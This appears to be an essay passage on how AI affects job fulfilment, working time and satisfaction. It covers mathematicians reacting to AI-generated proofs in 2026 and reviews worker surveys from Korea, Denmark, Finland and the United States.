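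On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that solves what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called a huge open problem. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". He reports that the three then checked the proof carefully before simplifying and clarifying it.

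The result makes almost no practical difference. The best earlier method without random choices was slower than linear time by a factor below five for any network anyone could build, and a method with random choices had already reached linear time. Nearly all the value lies in knowing the answer and understanding why it is true. Before AI, a researcher who worked on this problem hoped for the pleasure of finding the idea and the credit for it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it.

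Khanna and colleagues described who did what, but didn't say whether they found the remaining work tedious or rewarding. Checking a long proof line by line sounds like what Bankins and Formosa call minding the machine. However, Bainbridge's plant operator watches a process that somebody else designed and already understands, while Khanna, Putterman and Song were among the first people to understand the solution to a famous problem. Simplifying a proof also takes creativity, because it means working out which parts of the argument matter and why it works. Many mathematicians would happily spend a month on that, though some would still feel that they had missed the discovery.

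The fulfilment formula may be misleading here. Suppose a theorist works on a problem for 1,000 hours. She is stuck for the first 900, which she rates 4, and the solution comes together in the last 100, which she rates 10. Her average is 4.6. Suppose instead that AI finds the solution. She spends 100 hours verifying it, which she rates 4, and 100 hours simplifying it, which she rates 7. Her average rises to 5.5, but she has lost the 100 hours of solving the problem that she would have remembered in old age.

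The example assumes that she would have solved the problem. Most people who attack a famous problem fail, so they go through the 900 hours without reaching the last 100. If she had only a one in ten chance of success, AI would spare her a lot of frustration, and she would lose a triumph that was fairly unlikely anyway. But some researchers enjoy being stuck, or value the chance of a triumph so highly that they wouldn't give it up.

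The tasks that Khanna and colleagues kept may not stay with people for long either. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which came out the same month and cites their paper, acknowledges that two of OpenAI's models helped to develop some of the proofs and to draft and explain them. The researchers also released files for Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Once a computer checks the proof and AI drafts the explanation, the remaining work is mainly choosing the question and understanding the answer.

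### Rewards that survive a capable machine

Moshkovitz's experience illustrates how hard it can be to understand somebody else's answer. She had worked since about 2009 on the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems even a nearly best solution is extremely hard to find. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture on October 6, among 372 results. That night Moshkovitz texted that the proof felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". It cited earlier work that had little to do with the argument, and she thought it was impossible to read without help from AI.

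She then spent almost all her time for several weeks working it out with GPT-6 Astra and colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. According to Aaronson's *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (2026), by the end of October she probably understood it as well as anyone and had given two well-received talks on it. Aaronson guessed that she was feeling "probably all" the emotions there are. AI had reached the goal of her career before she did, but it had also proved that she was right to believe the conjecture when many colleagues doubted it. Her own messages were also mixed. She pictured a future that would be "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas" that AI could help check and carry out.

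She had an audience and a permanent place in the field, but a graduate student who spent the same weeks on the same proof might have gained very little. Aaronson worried that explaining messy AI proofs could become "thankless, barely-credited, competitive, and unfun", because OpenAI had published everything at once and anyone could race to explain it. Anthropic handled two results differently that week. Its model supplied the crucial idea for faster solutions to two old problems, and the company paid Virginia Williams and Josh Alman to write them up and announce them. They got the credit and some peace while they worked. The drawback is that a private company then chooses which mathematicians get the interesting work.

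In both cases, the remaining task was to turn an AI's proof into something people could understand. How rewarding it was depended on whether anyone had to race to do it and who got the credit.

#### Asking the question

A person can also get satisfaction from having asked a good question. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured a limit on how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. AI proved the conjecture in November 2026. Aaronson had cared enough about it to blog in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. But in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) sounded mostly pleased and joked that people should listen more to someone whose prediction had come true.

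It is easier to be pleased when AI answers a question you posed than when it answers one you were trying to solve. The person who poses a conjecture keeps the credit for it, whoever proves it. But the reward of posing questions can't replace the reward of solving them for everybody. A field with thousands of researchers needs many people to work on questions that others have asked, and it isn't obvious that AI will stay worse than people at asking them. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) says that anyone who believes AI can't pose problems or build theories is "bound to be disappointed".

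After OpenAI's publication, a group of mathematicians who advise on the release of AI results said that the future of research "cannot consist only of understanding results produced by AI labs", and that mathematicians need computing power and access to AI to pursue their own questions. They were asking for what the job characteristics model calls autonomy, and did not object to losing the proofs themselves.

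#### Mathematicians who welcome the change

Some mathematicians are enthusiastic about AI. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls it "a fantastic tool" and has used it to prove and formalise new theorems, write software, prepare teaching notes, proofread exams and get through administrative tasks. Much of this is the drudgery that AI companies promise to take over, but Baker also hands over some of the interesting work, such as proving new theorems. Baker limits the praise to "me personally, at this stage in my career" and worries about what the field could lose.

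Someone with an established reputation can treat a theorem that AI helped to prove as a bonus, while a postdoc needs theorems to get a job. Oxford University Press's *A generational divide*, an older survey of 2,300 researchers, weakly supports this. In it, 25% of early-career researchers had sceptical or challenging views of AI, compared with 19% of those later in their careers. Among the programmers Mali and colleagues surveyed, however, the experienced ones had the more negative view. Perhaps the experienced programmers had lost a skill they were proud of, while the early-career researchers were worried about careers they hadn't yet secured. But the two surveys asked about different things, so the contrast may mean very little.

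Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, go further than Baker. They find the growth of mathematical knowledge "extremely exciting", but think it has serious drawbacks. They expect AI to end mathematics' "ownership culture", in which people build careers on being first to prove something. They want mathematicians to concentrate on understanding, judgement and communication. There would be plenty to do, such as interpreting AI's findings and correcting mistakes in the existing literature.

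Repairing old papers could feel like a treasure hunt or a chore. Etingof and Gerovitch also propose giving papers less weight in hiring and relying more on talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring. Under that system, Moshkovitz's weeks of work on the OpenAI proof would count for a lot even if she were a student. Their proposal addresses the career part of the problem, but it can't do much for someone who simply wanted to be the first to know a result.

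#### No way to keep a problem for oneself

An engineer who loves writing features can sometimes choose not to delegate them. A mathematician has less control, because even if she refuses to use AI, someone else can give the open problem she is working on to a model. After OpenAI's release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson considered it untenable to demand that nobody spoil mathematicians' fun, since anyone has always been free to try a problem and nobody could enforce such a rule.

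He is probably right that nobody could enforce it, but the complaint describes a real loss. Part of the value of proving a theorem by hand was that nobody had proved it before. Working through the proof is no longer research, though she can still do it for pleasure, as people do with chess puzzles.

How much this hurts also depends on how the person who gets the result first treats the group. In Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, a mathematician describes a group that was partway through a long project when an outsider named Aluna reached the result first, using an OpenAI model and a 43-hour computation. The method would have taken the group months to develop. Aluna could have published alone but invited them to write a joint paper. The visitor in the early-career survey had done much the same with another group's problem, apparently without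 such an invitation. The Monash Lens mathematician has another collaboration that excludes AI on ethical grounds.

Some want institutions to protect the choice to work without AI. According to Windows on Theory, a mathematician named Weinreich has proposed that departments reserve jobs for people who avoid AI and give more weight to AI-free papers in tenure decisions. This would let people work by hand without giving up a career. But compliance would be hard to check, and AI-free papers would still have to compete with other papers for attention.

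### Two kinds of passion at Chinese universities

Most mathematicians in these accounts have mixed feelings about AI, and a study of university faculty tried to measure such feelings. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *When does working with AI empower or entrap university faculty?*, used a theory that distinguishes harmonious passion from obsessive passion. People with harmonious passion are enthusiastic about an activity they choose freely and can put down, while people with obsessive passion feel pressure to continue and find it hard to stop.

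One study surveyed 252 faculty members in mainland China from October 2025 and another 363 around the turn of the year. All of them had used generative AI in their academic work, and about three quarters used it regularly or very often. The questionnaire measured how deeply they engaged with AI, for example by brainstorming with it or consulting it before important decisions, and how passionate they were about using it. It did not measure their passion for teaching or research, so the study can't show whether AI made the rest of the job more or less rewarding.

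Faculty who engaged more with AI scored higher on both harmonious passion (enthusiasm) and obsessive passion (compulsion). In the first survey, people whose engagement was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.54 standard deviations higher on harmonious passion and 0.46 higher on obsessive passion. The second survey gave similar results, 0.56 and 0.52. The link with harmonious passion was stronger for people who saw themselves as independent and self-directed, but the link with obsessive passion was about the same as for everyone else, so seeing oneself as independent apparently doesn't protect against compulsion.

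Zhu and Zhang describe one pattern as empowering and the other as a trap. Their second survey also asked about job crafting, which means changing one's own tasks, working relationships or view of the job without being told to. Harmonious passion was associated with more job crafting (0.46) and obsessive passion with slightly less (−0.14).

The evidence for the trap looks weaker in the details, because the negative link between obsessive passion and job crafting appears only after adjusting for harmonious passion. Without that adjustment, the correlation was 0.015, which is practically zero. Lecturers who scored higher on one passion also tended to score higher on the other, with a correlation of 0.22 in the first survey and 0.34 in the second, so the same lecturer can seemingly have both feelings about the same tool. The average lecturer was not passionate in either way, since all the average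 scores were between 3.7 and 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The study can't show that using AI causes either feeling, because it surveyed people only once, and enthusiasts will naturally use AI more. Some of the questions also overlap. Adjusting one's workflow counts as engagement with AI, but it is also close to job crafting. Paying for AI counts as engagement too, though many of the young mathematicians paid for it and disliked it. A lecturer who subscribes out of fear of falling behind would score the same on that question as one who is eager to use AI.

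## Job satisfaction and working time across whole workforces

Most surveys of engineers and mathematicians reached no more than a few hundred self-selected people. Larger studies have since covered thousands of workers in Korea, Denmark and Finland, and millions of job reviews in the United States. They give little sign that AI has made the average worker much happier or unhappier. Their findings on working time vary more. Korean workers who used AI worked slightly less, while Americans in occupations exposed to AI worked longer days.

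### Where Korean workers' saved time went

In May and June 2025, Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 Korean workers and weighted the answers to represent the country's workforce. Workers estimated how AI had changed the weekly hours they spent on each of their main tasks, and how much they now produced if their output before AI counted as 100. They also reported how many of their hours at work they spent working, excluding breaks and idle time.

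About 37% had used generative AI for work in the previous week. Their working time had fallen by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of these users had saved almost nothing, while a small group had saved more than 20% of their working time.

People who saved more time did not produce more. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008. The share of users' time at work spent on leisure, such as longer breaks, rose by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly did the same work in less time and rested more.

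The figures don't fully support the word "mainly". In a 40-hour week, 1.3 points is about half an hour, a third of the time saved. Leisure would explain nearly all of the saving if the 1.3 points applied to the whole workforce, whose working time fell by 1.4%, but Suh and Oh give it as the figure for users. Some users may have gone home earlier.

The near-zero correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. About 36% of users said they now produced less than before, and 40% of those said this was because they weren't used to the tools. People find it hard to judge whether their output has risen or fallen by 5%, and random errors in these guesses push the correlation towards zero even if people who save time do produce more.

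#### How much satisfaction an hour is worth

Suh and Oh also asked users how AI had changed their job satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to 5. They then used a regression to compare users who were alike in other respects, such as age, education and change in output. Each additional percentage point of working time saved was associated with a score 0.039 points higher, so an engineer who saved 12% of her working time would report a score about 0.4 points higher than a similar colleague who saved 2%.

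Even large time savings went with only modest gains in job satisfaction. The average user saved 3.8% of their time, which corresponds to a gain of about 0.15 on an eleven-point scale. Higher output was linked to an even smaller gain, 0.07 for a ten-point rise. The whole regression explained about 12% of the differences between people's answers. Respondents judged AI's effect on both their time and their satisfaction, so those who like AI may have given generous answers to both questions.

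Programmers might gain more, because they save more time. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports on a European Central Bank survey in which the median AI user saved three hours a week, but people who used AI to write or debug code saved almost eight. Eight hours is 20% of a 40-hour week, so the Korean regression would predict a gain of about 0.8. However, this prediction extends a pattern found among all kinds of workers to an unusually large saving, and it doesn't account for what programmers do with the time. The engineers in earlier surveys who lost focus or control wouldn't necessarily regain either by finishing sooner.

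#### Fulfilling tasks

Working less can improve a job, but the fulfilment formula also depends on which tasks fill the remaining hours. Suh and Oh therefore asked whether each task gave people a sense of personal fulfilment or achievement. The share of time spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others. Relatively few workers clearly gained both shorter hours and a larger share of time on fulfilling tasks.

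Among science and engineering professionals, a single task accounted for 66% of the time saved on average, and among IT professionals it was 64%. Whether these technical workers' mix of tasks improved therefore probably depends largely on how much they enjoyed that one task. The percentages are rough because the groups had only 72 and 65 people.

Professionals also used the time differently from other workers. In June 2026 the Bank of Korea published a further analysis of the survey, described in Asia Business Daily's *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch*. It found that output did rise among professionals, the self-employed and heavy users of AI. These groups have more freedom in how they work or more to gain from producing more. Engineers and researchers may therefore get less extra rest than the Korean average suggests.

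### New tasks in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked Danish workers what they did with the time AI chatbots saved them. Their late-2024 survey covered 25,000 people in 11 occupations that chatbots could help most, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. The researchers linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours.

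About 85% of chatbot users said they had moved the saved time to other tasks, and about 30% said they spent more time on the same tasks (people could apparently give more than one answer). Fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. The Korean result seems to be the opposite, but the difference may come from how the surveys measured leisure. The Danes had to report resting more directly, while Suh and Oh calculated leisure from the hours Koreans reported. People may find it easier to report a shorter working week than to admit to longer breaks.

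Among chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote the tools, 8% had taken on tasks that didn't exist before, compared with about 17% where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them or offered training. About 35% of the new AI-related work was checking the quality of AI output or making sure AI use followed the rules. Another 26% was fitting AI into the workplace, which was especially common among software developers and IT support staff. Most of the rest was producing content with AI.

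The new tasks include both kinds of work that Bankins and Formosa distinguished. A lawyer who writes a company's policy on AI is managing the machine, while a teacher who looks for AI-written homework is minding it. The burdens of automation can fall unevenly. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot for work still had new tasks because of chatbots, mostly dealing with their students' use, so they had extra checking to do and saved no time.

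If 17% of users have new tasks and about a third of that work is checking, roughly one user in twenty has taken on checking as a new task. But this estimate leaves out most of the checking that engineers complain about, because people probably count reading through a chatbot's draft as part of writing.

Humlum and Vestergaard also compared the recorded hours of chatbot users and similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release, up to December 2024. They found no difference and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%, which is under an hour in a 37-hour week. This held for people who used chatbots every day and for workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Official records are more reliable than memory, but they would probably miss unpaid work done at home.

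### Satisfaction that rises and then falls

*Curse or Blessing* (Schulz, Bendig and colleagues, 2025) examined 509 large American companies between 2009 and 2020. As a company adopted more AI, its employees' job satisfaction first rose and then fell.

The researchers based their prediction on job characteristics theory. At low levels of use, AI takes over repetitive work and leaves more time for complex tasks. At high levels, it takes over the complex tasks too, and people lose autonomy, status and the feeling that their skills matter. *Curse or Blessing?*, the researchers' summary in the Journal of Management Studies, reports that 11 follow-up interviews fit this account. Employees welcomed AI that filtered information, caught errors or suggested options, but became sceptical when it dictated workflows or overruled their judgement.

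The statistical turning point is much harder to apply. The satisfaction scores come from more than 2.4 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. The measure of AI adoption is how much managers talked about AI with financial analysts on earnings calls. An engineering team can't use a peak in satisfaction at a certain level of such talk to decide whether to delegate 30% or 70% of its tasks. Managers may also talk about AI most when competitors are catching up or when they plan to cut costs, and either could make employees unhappy regardless of the software's effects.

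Satisfaction peaked at different levels of adoption in different companies. In companies that experimented a lot with new products and ways of working, it kept rising until a higher level of adoption. This may be good news for research and engineering teams, since experimenting is part of their job. In companies with strict rules and dedicated staff for managing data, satisfaction rose and fell less, and concerns about AI appeared earlier.

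The data end two years before ChatGPT's release, so they mostly describe older systems that sorted, predicted and recommended. Schulz and colleagues expect the pattern to persist. Drawing on interviews, the University of Münster's *Balancing Act* notes that extra tasks often filled the time AI freed, which is similar to what engineers later reported. Employees also liked needing less help from colleagues they would rather avoid, a benefit rarely mentioned in discussions of loneliness.

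### Why AI users look happier than other workers

Surveys that ask AI users whether it has improved their job get mostly positive answers. *Reaping and Sharing the Benefits of AI in the Workforce* (Pearson, 2025), a set of workshop slides, cites the OECD's 2023 Employment Outlook, in which 63% of workers said AI had improved their enjoyment of their job. The OECD's *AI and work* shows that such answers came from people in manufacturing and finance who already worked with AI. In a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey reported by IT-Online, 67% of regular users said AI had improved their job satisfaction, although 41% said it had increased their mental load.

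These figures leave out people who tried AI and gave it up, and those whose jobs got worse because of other people's use of AI. They also depend on users' estimates of how they would have felt without it. A better test is to ask everyone how satisfied they are with their jobs, without mentioning AI in the question, and then compare users with non-users.

*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) is based on a 2023 survey of 5,742 Finnish employees, with a 71% response rate. About 9% used AI in their own work, and another 19% didn't use it themselves but worked in places that did. The survey counted machine translation, speech recognition and data analysis as AI, as well as chatbots, so the results aren't only about generative AI.

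On a scale from 1 to 5, AI users were 0.134 points more satisfied with their jobs than people whose workplaces had no AI. Coworkers who didn't use AI were also more satisfied than that group, by 0.098 points, so most of the users' advantage is probably due to workplaces with AI being better places to work in other ways. After Bryson and colleagues adjusted for occupation, education, health, remote work and other differences, the users' advantage fell to 0.053, which chance could easily explain. The sample included only 585 users, so they can't rule out a small real benefit.

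Work engagement, meaning energy and enthusiasm for work, gave a different result. The survey measured it with statements such as "I feel happy when I am deep in my work", which comes close to flow. After the same adjustments, AI users scored 0.103 higher, about an eighth of a standard deviation. The 99 people who fully agreed that AI was an essential part of their work scored 0.311 higher, about a third of a standard deviation. This doesn't fit a simple rise and fall, which would leave the heaviest users worse off, but Schulz and colleagues measured companies, not individuals. In 2023, people who called AI essential to their work may often have been those who built it and had chosen the field because it interested them.

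#### Motivated people adopt AI first

People who take up AI already differ from those who don't. In Korea, workers with higher intrinsic motivation were about six percentage points more likely to use generative AI, even after Suh and Oh accounted for age, education, income and occupation. This selection alone can make AI appear to improve job satisfaction.

Suppose 100 motivated workers rate their jobs 7 out of 10, 100 others rate theirs 5, and using AI doesn't affect anyone's rating. If 53 of the motivated workers and 47 of the others use AI, the average rating is 6.06 among users and 5.94 among non-users. A company selling AI could survey these workers and accurately report that AI users are more satisfied, even though AI didn't cause the difference.

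Adjusting for occupation and education doesn't remove this problem, because two programmers with the same degree can differ greatly in how much they like programming. Suh and Oh reduced it by asking how satisfaction had *changed* because of AI, since someone who has always loved the job has no reason to report a change. But this question requires people to judge the cause of their own feelings. Views of AI also seem to depend on people's general outlook. Cyprus Mail reports that in the European Central Bank's survey, workers with a negative view of AI were also more pessimistic about the economy and their own incomes.

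Selection can also make AI look worse as it spreads. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that people who expect to gain the most from a chatbot will start using it on their own, so those who start only when an employer encourages everyone to are likely to benefit less. The average benefit among users could therefore fall even if nobody's experience got worse. Even so, Danish users whose employers encouraged chatbots reported larger benefits than other users, including greater job satisfaction. Either encouragement helps, or the employers who offer it were already better.

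### Longer days in the United States

*AI and the Extended Workday* (2025), by Jiang, Park and colleagues, uses time diaries, a better measure of working time than people's general impressions. The diaries come from the American Time Use Survey, which asks thousands of people each year to account for the previous day in blocks of 15 minutes. Jiang and colleagues analysed about 124,000 diaries from 2004 to 2023. They left out the technology sector to focus on people who use AI rather than invent it, which also excludes many of the engineers and researchers discussed earlier.

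The diaries don't record whether anyone used AI, so Jiang and colleagues used a language model to compare each occupation's tasks with about 9,000 influential AI patents. They ranked occupations by how closely the tasks matched the patents, treating a closer match as greater exposure to AI. People in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure worked 2.25 hours a week longer than people in one at the 25th percentile. Exposed occupations include many management and analyst jobs, where long hours were common anyway. The difference was roughly half as large when the researchers compared the same occupation at different levels of exposure over time.

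The gap widened after ChatGPT's release. Between 2022 and 2023, working time in the more exposed occupation grew by 3.75 hours a week relative to the less exposed one, and leisure shrank by about as much. ChatGPT alone is unlikely to explain this change. If the share of workers using it were 25 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation, each of those additional users would have had to work 15 extra hours a week to produce the difference. Higher expectations for everyone may explain part of the change, but other changes to office jobs in those years probably contributed.

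Over the whole period, the lost leisure was mostly time spent relaxing, socialising and travelling, while screen time hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues consider this loss worse than the hours alone suggest, because activities away from screens help people recover more.

They also used 2.6 million Glassdoor reviews to compare occupations within the same company. The same difference in exposure was associated with ratings 0.026 lower for overall satisfaction and 0.025 lower for work-life balance, on a scale from 1 to 5. Both differences are tiny, under 1% of the average rating. Still, neither AI nor the higher pay in the more exposed occupations had made people more satisfied.

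#### Productivity, monitoring and bargaining power

Jiang and colleagues examined why a time-saving tool might lengthen the working day. One possible reason is that the tool makes an hour of work worth more, so employers want more hours and workers have more reason to supply them. Consistent with this, the increase in hours was larger in occupations where AI mostly complements people's work instead of replacing it.

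Monitoring can also lengthen working hours. When the pandemic moved office work into people's homes in 2020, many employers adopted software that tracks what staff do. Among jobs that people could do remotely, those more exposed to AI monitoring had working weeks about 2.2 hours longer afterwards. Self-employed people, who have no employer watching them, showed no such change. Employees in exposed occupations also complained more about surveillance in reviews of their employers, but they did not complain more about the risk of losing their jobs.

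Bargaining power also seems to matter. Where employers struggled to keep skilled staff, the increase in working time was 2.9 hours a week smaller than elsewhere. Workers who can easily leave can apparently insist on keeping some of the time that AI saves. That could apply to a sought-after software engineer, though less so in a year of layoffs.

### Why the Korean and American results differ

The main results vary with how each study measured AI.

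| Study | Measure of AI | Working time | Job satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and Oh, Korea, 2025 | Own use | Down 3.8% among users | Slightly higher with more time saved |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark, 2024 | Own use and employer's policy | No change in recorded hours | Users report more where employers encourage AI |
| Bryson and colleagues, Finland, 2023 | Own use | Not measured | No clear link, but higher engagement |
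| Schulz and colleagues, US, 2009–2020 | Talk about AI on earnings calls | Not measured | Rises, then falls |
| Jiang and colleagues, US, 2004–2023 | Match between tasks and AI patents | 2.25 hours a week longer in more exposed occupations | Very slightly lower |

The two studies that measured people's own use of AI found that working time stayed the same or fell slightly. The study that found longer days measured exposure rather than use, mostly before generative AI. The influential patents in its data include early auto-completion and Apple's touch gestures, so its result partly reflects the effects of two decades of smartphones and office software. These differences are probably the main reason the studies disagree.

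Measuring exposure to AI has one advantage over measuring its use. If AI raises what employers expect of everybody, as it did at the technology company that Ranganathan and Ye observed, users and non-users both work longer, and comparing them won't reveal the increase. The American diaries could reveal such an increase. However, it would probably have appeared in the Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots too, and recorded hours there didn't change.

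The studies also measure working time differently. Suh and Oh leave out breaks and idle minutes. Americans who filled in diaries in 15-minute blocks would be unlikely to record five idle minutes, so their longer days could include more rest than they seem to. This makes the results easier to reconcile, but it doesn't explain why the days got longer.

Suh and Oh explain the extra rest by saying that many employees have a fixed amount of work to do. Someone who must process 50 applications a week gains nothing by processing 60, so she processes 50 and relaxes. This explanation fits the rise in output among professionals and the self-employed, who are less likely to have such quotas. It doesn't explain why 36% of users said they produced less, since a fixed quota should keep output level. Suh and Oh also did not test the explanation directly by comparing people with and without quotas.

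Even where quotas exist, employers may raise them. Kim notes in a Bank of Korea report that only 9.6% of Korean companies had adopted AI in 2024, although 51.8% of workers used it for their jobs by mid-2025. Many employers may not have known how much faster the work had become. An employee who can meet her quota in 38.5 hours instead of 40 saves an hour and a half, but a 4% higher quota would use up that time.

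Competition could explain why American employers took back the time sooner, and the results on bargaining power are consistent with this. But nobody has run the same test in Korea, where employees don't obviously have more power over their employers than Americans do. Finland may be a better contrast, because Bryson and colleagues suggest that its strong unions and social safety nets soften both the benefits and the harms of AI. That might be why they found so little change in job satisfaction, but they couldn't test this either because they had data from only one country.

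Another weakness of the Korean figures is that they are self-reported. An office worker's estimate of 90 minutes saved could be as far off as the estimates in METR's first trial. Diaries avoid this error because people record what they did yesterday rather than estimate what AI did for them. But they can't show what the same person would have done without AI, which requires random assignment. The six-month experiment with an AI tool for email and documents used random assignment and found a drop in after-hours work, which is closer to the Korean result than to the American one.
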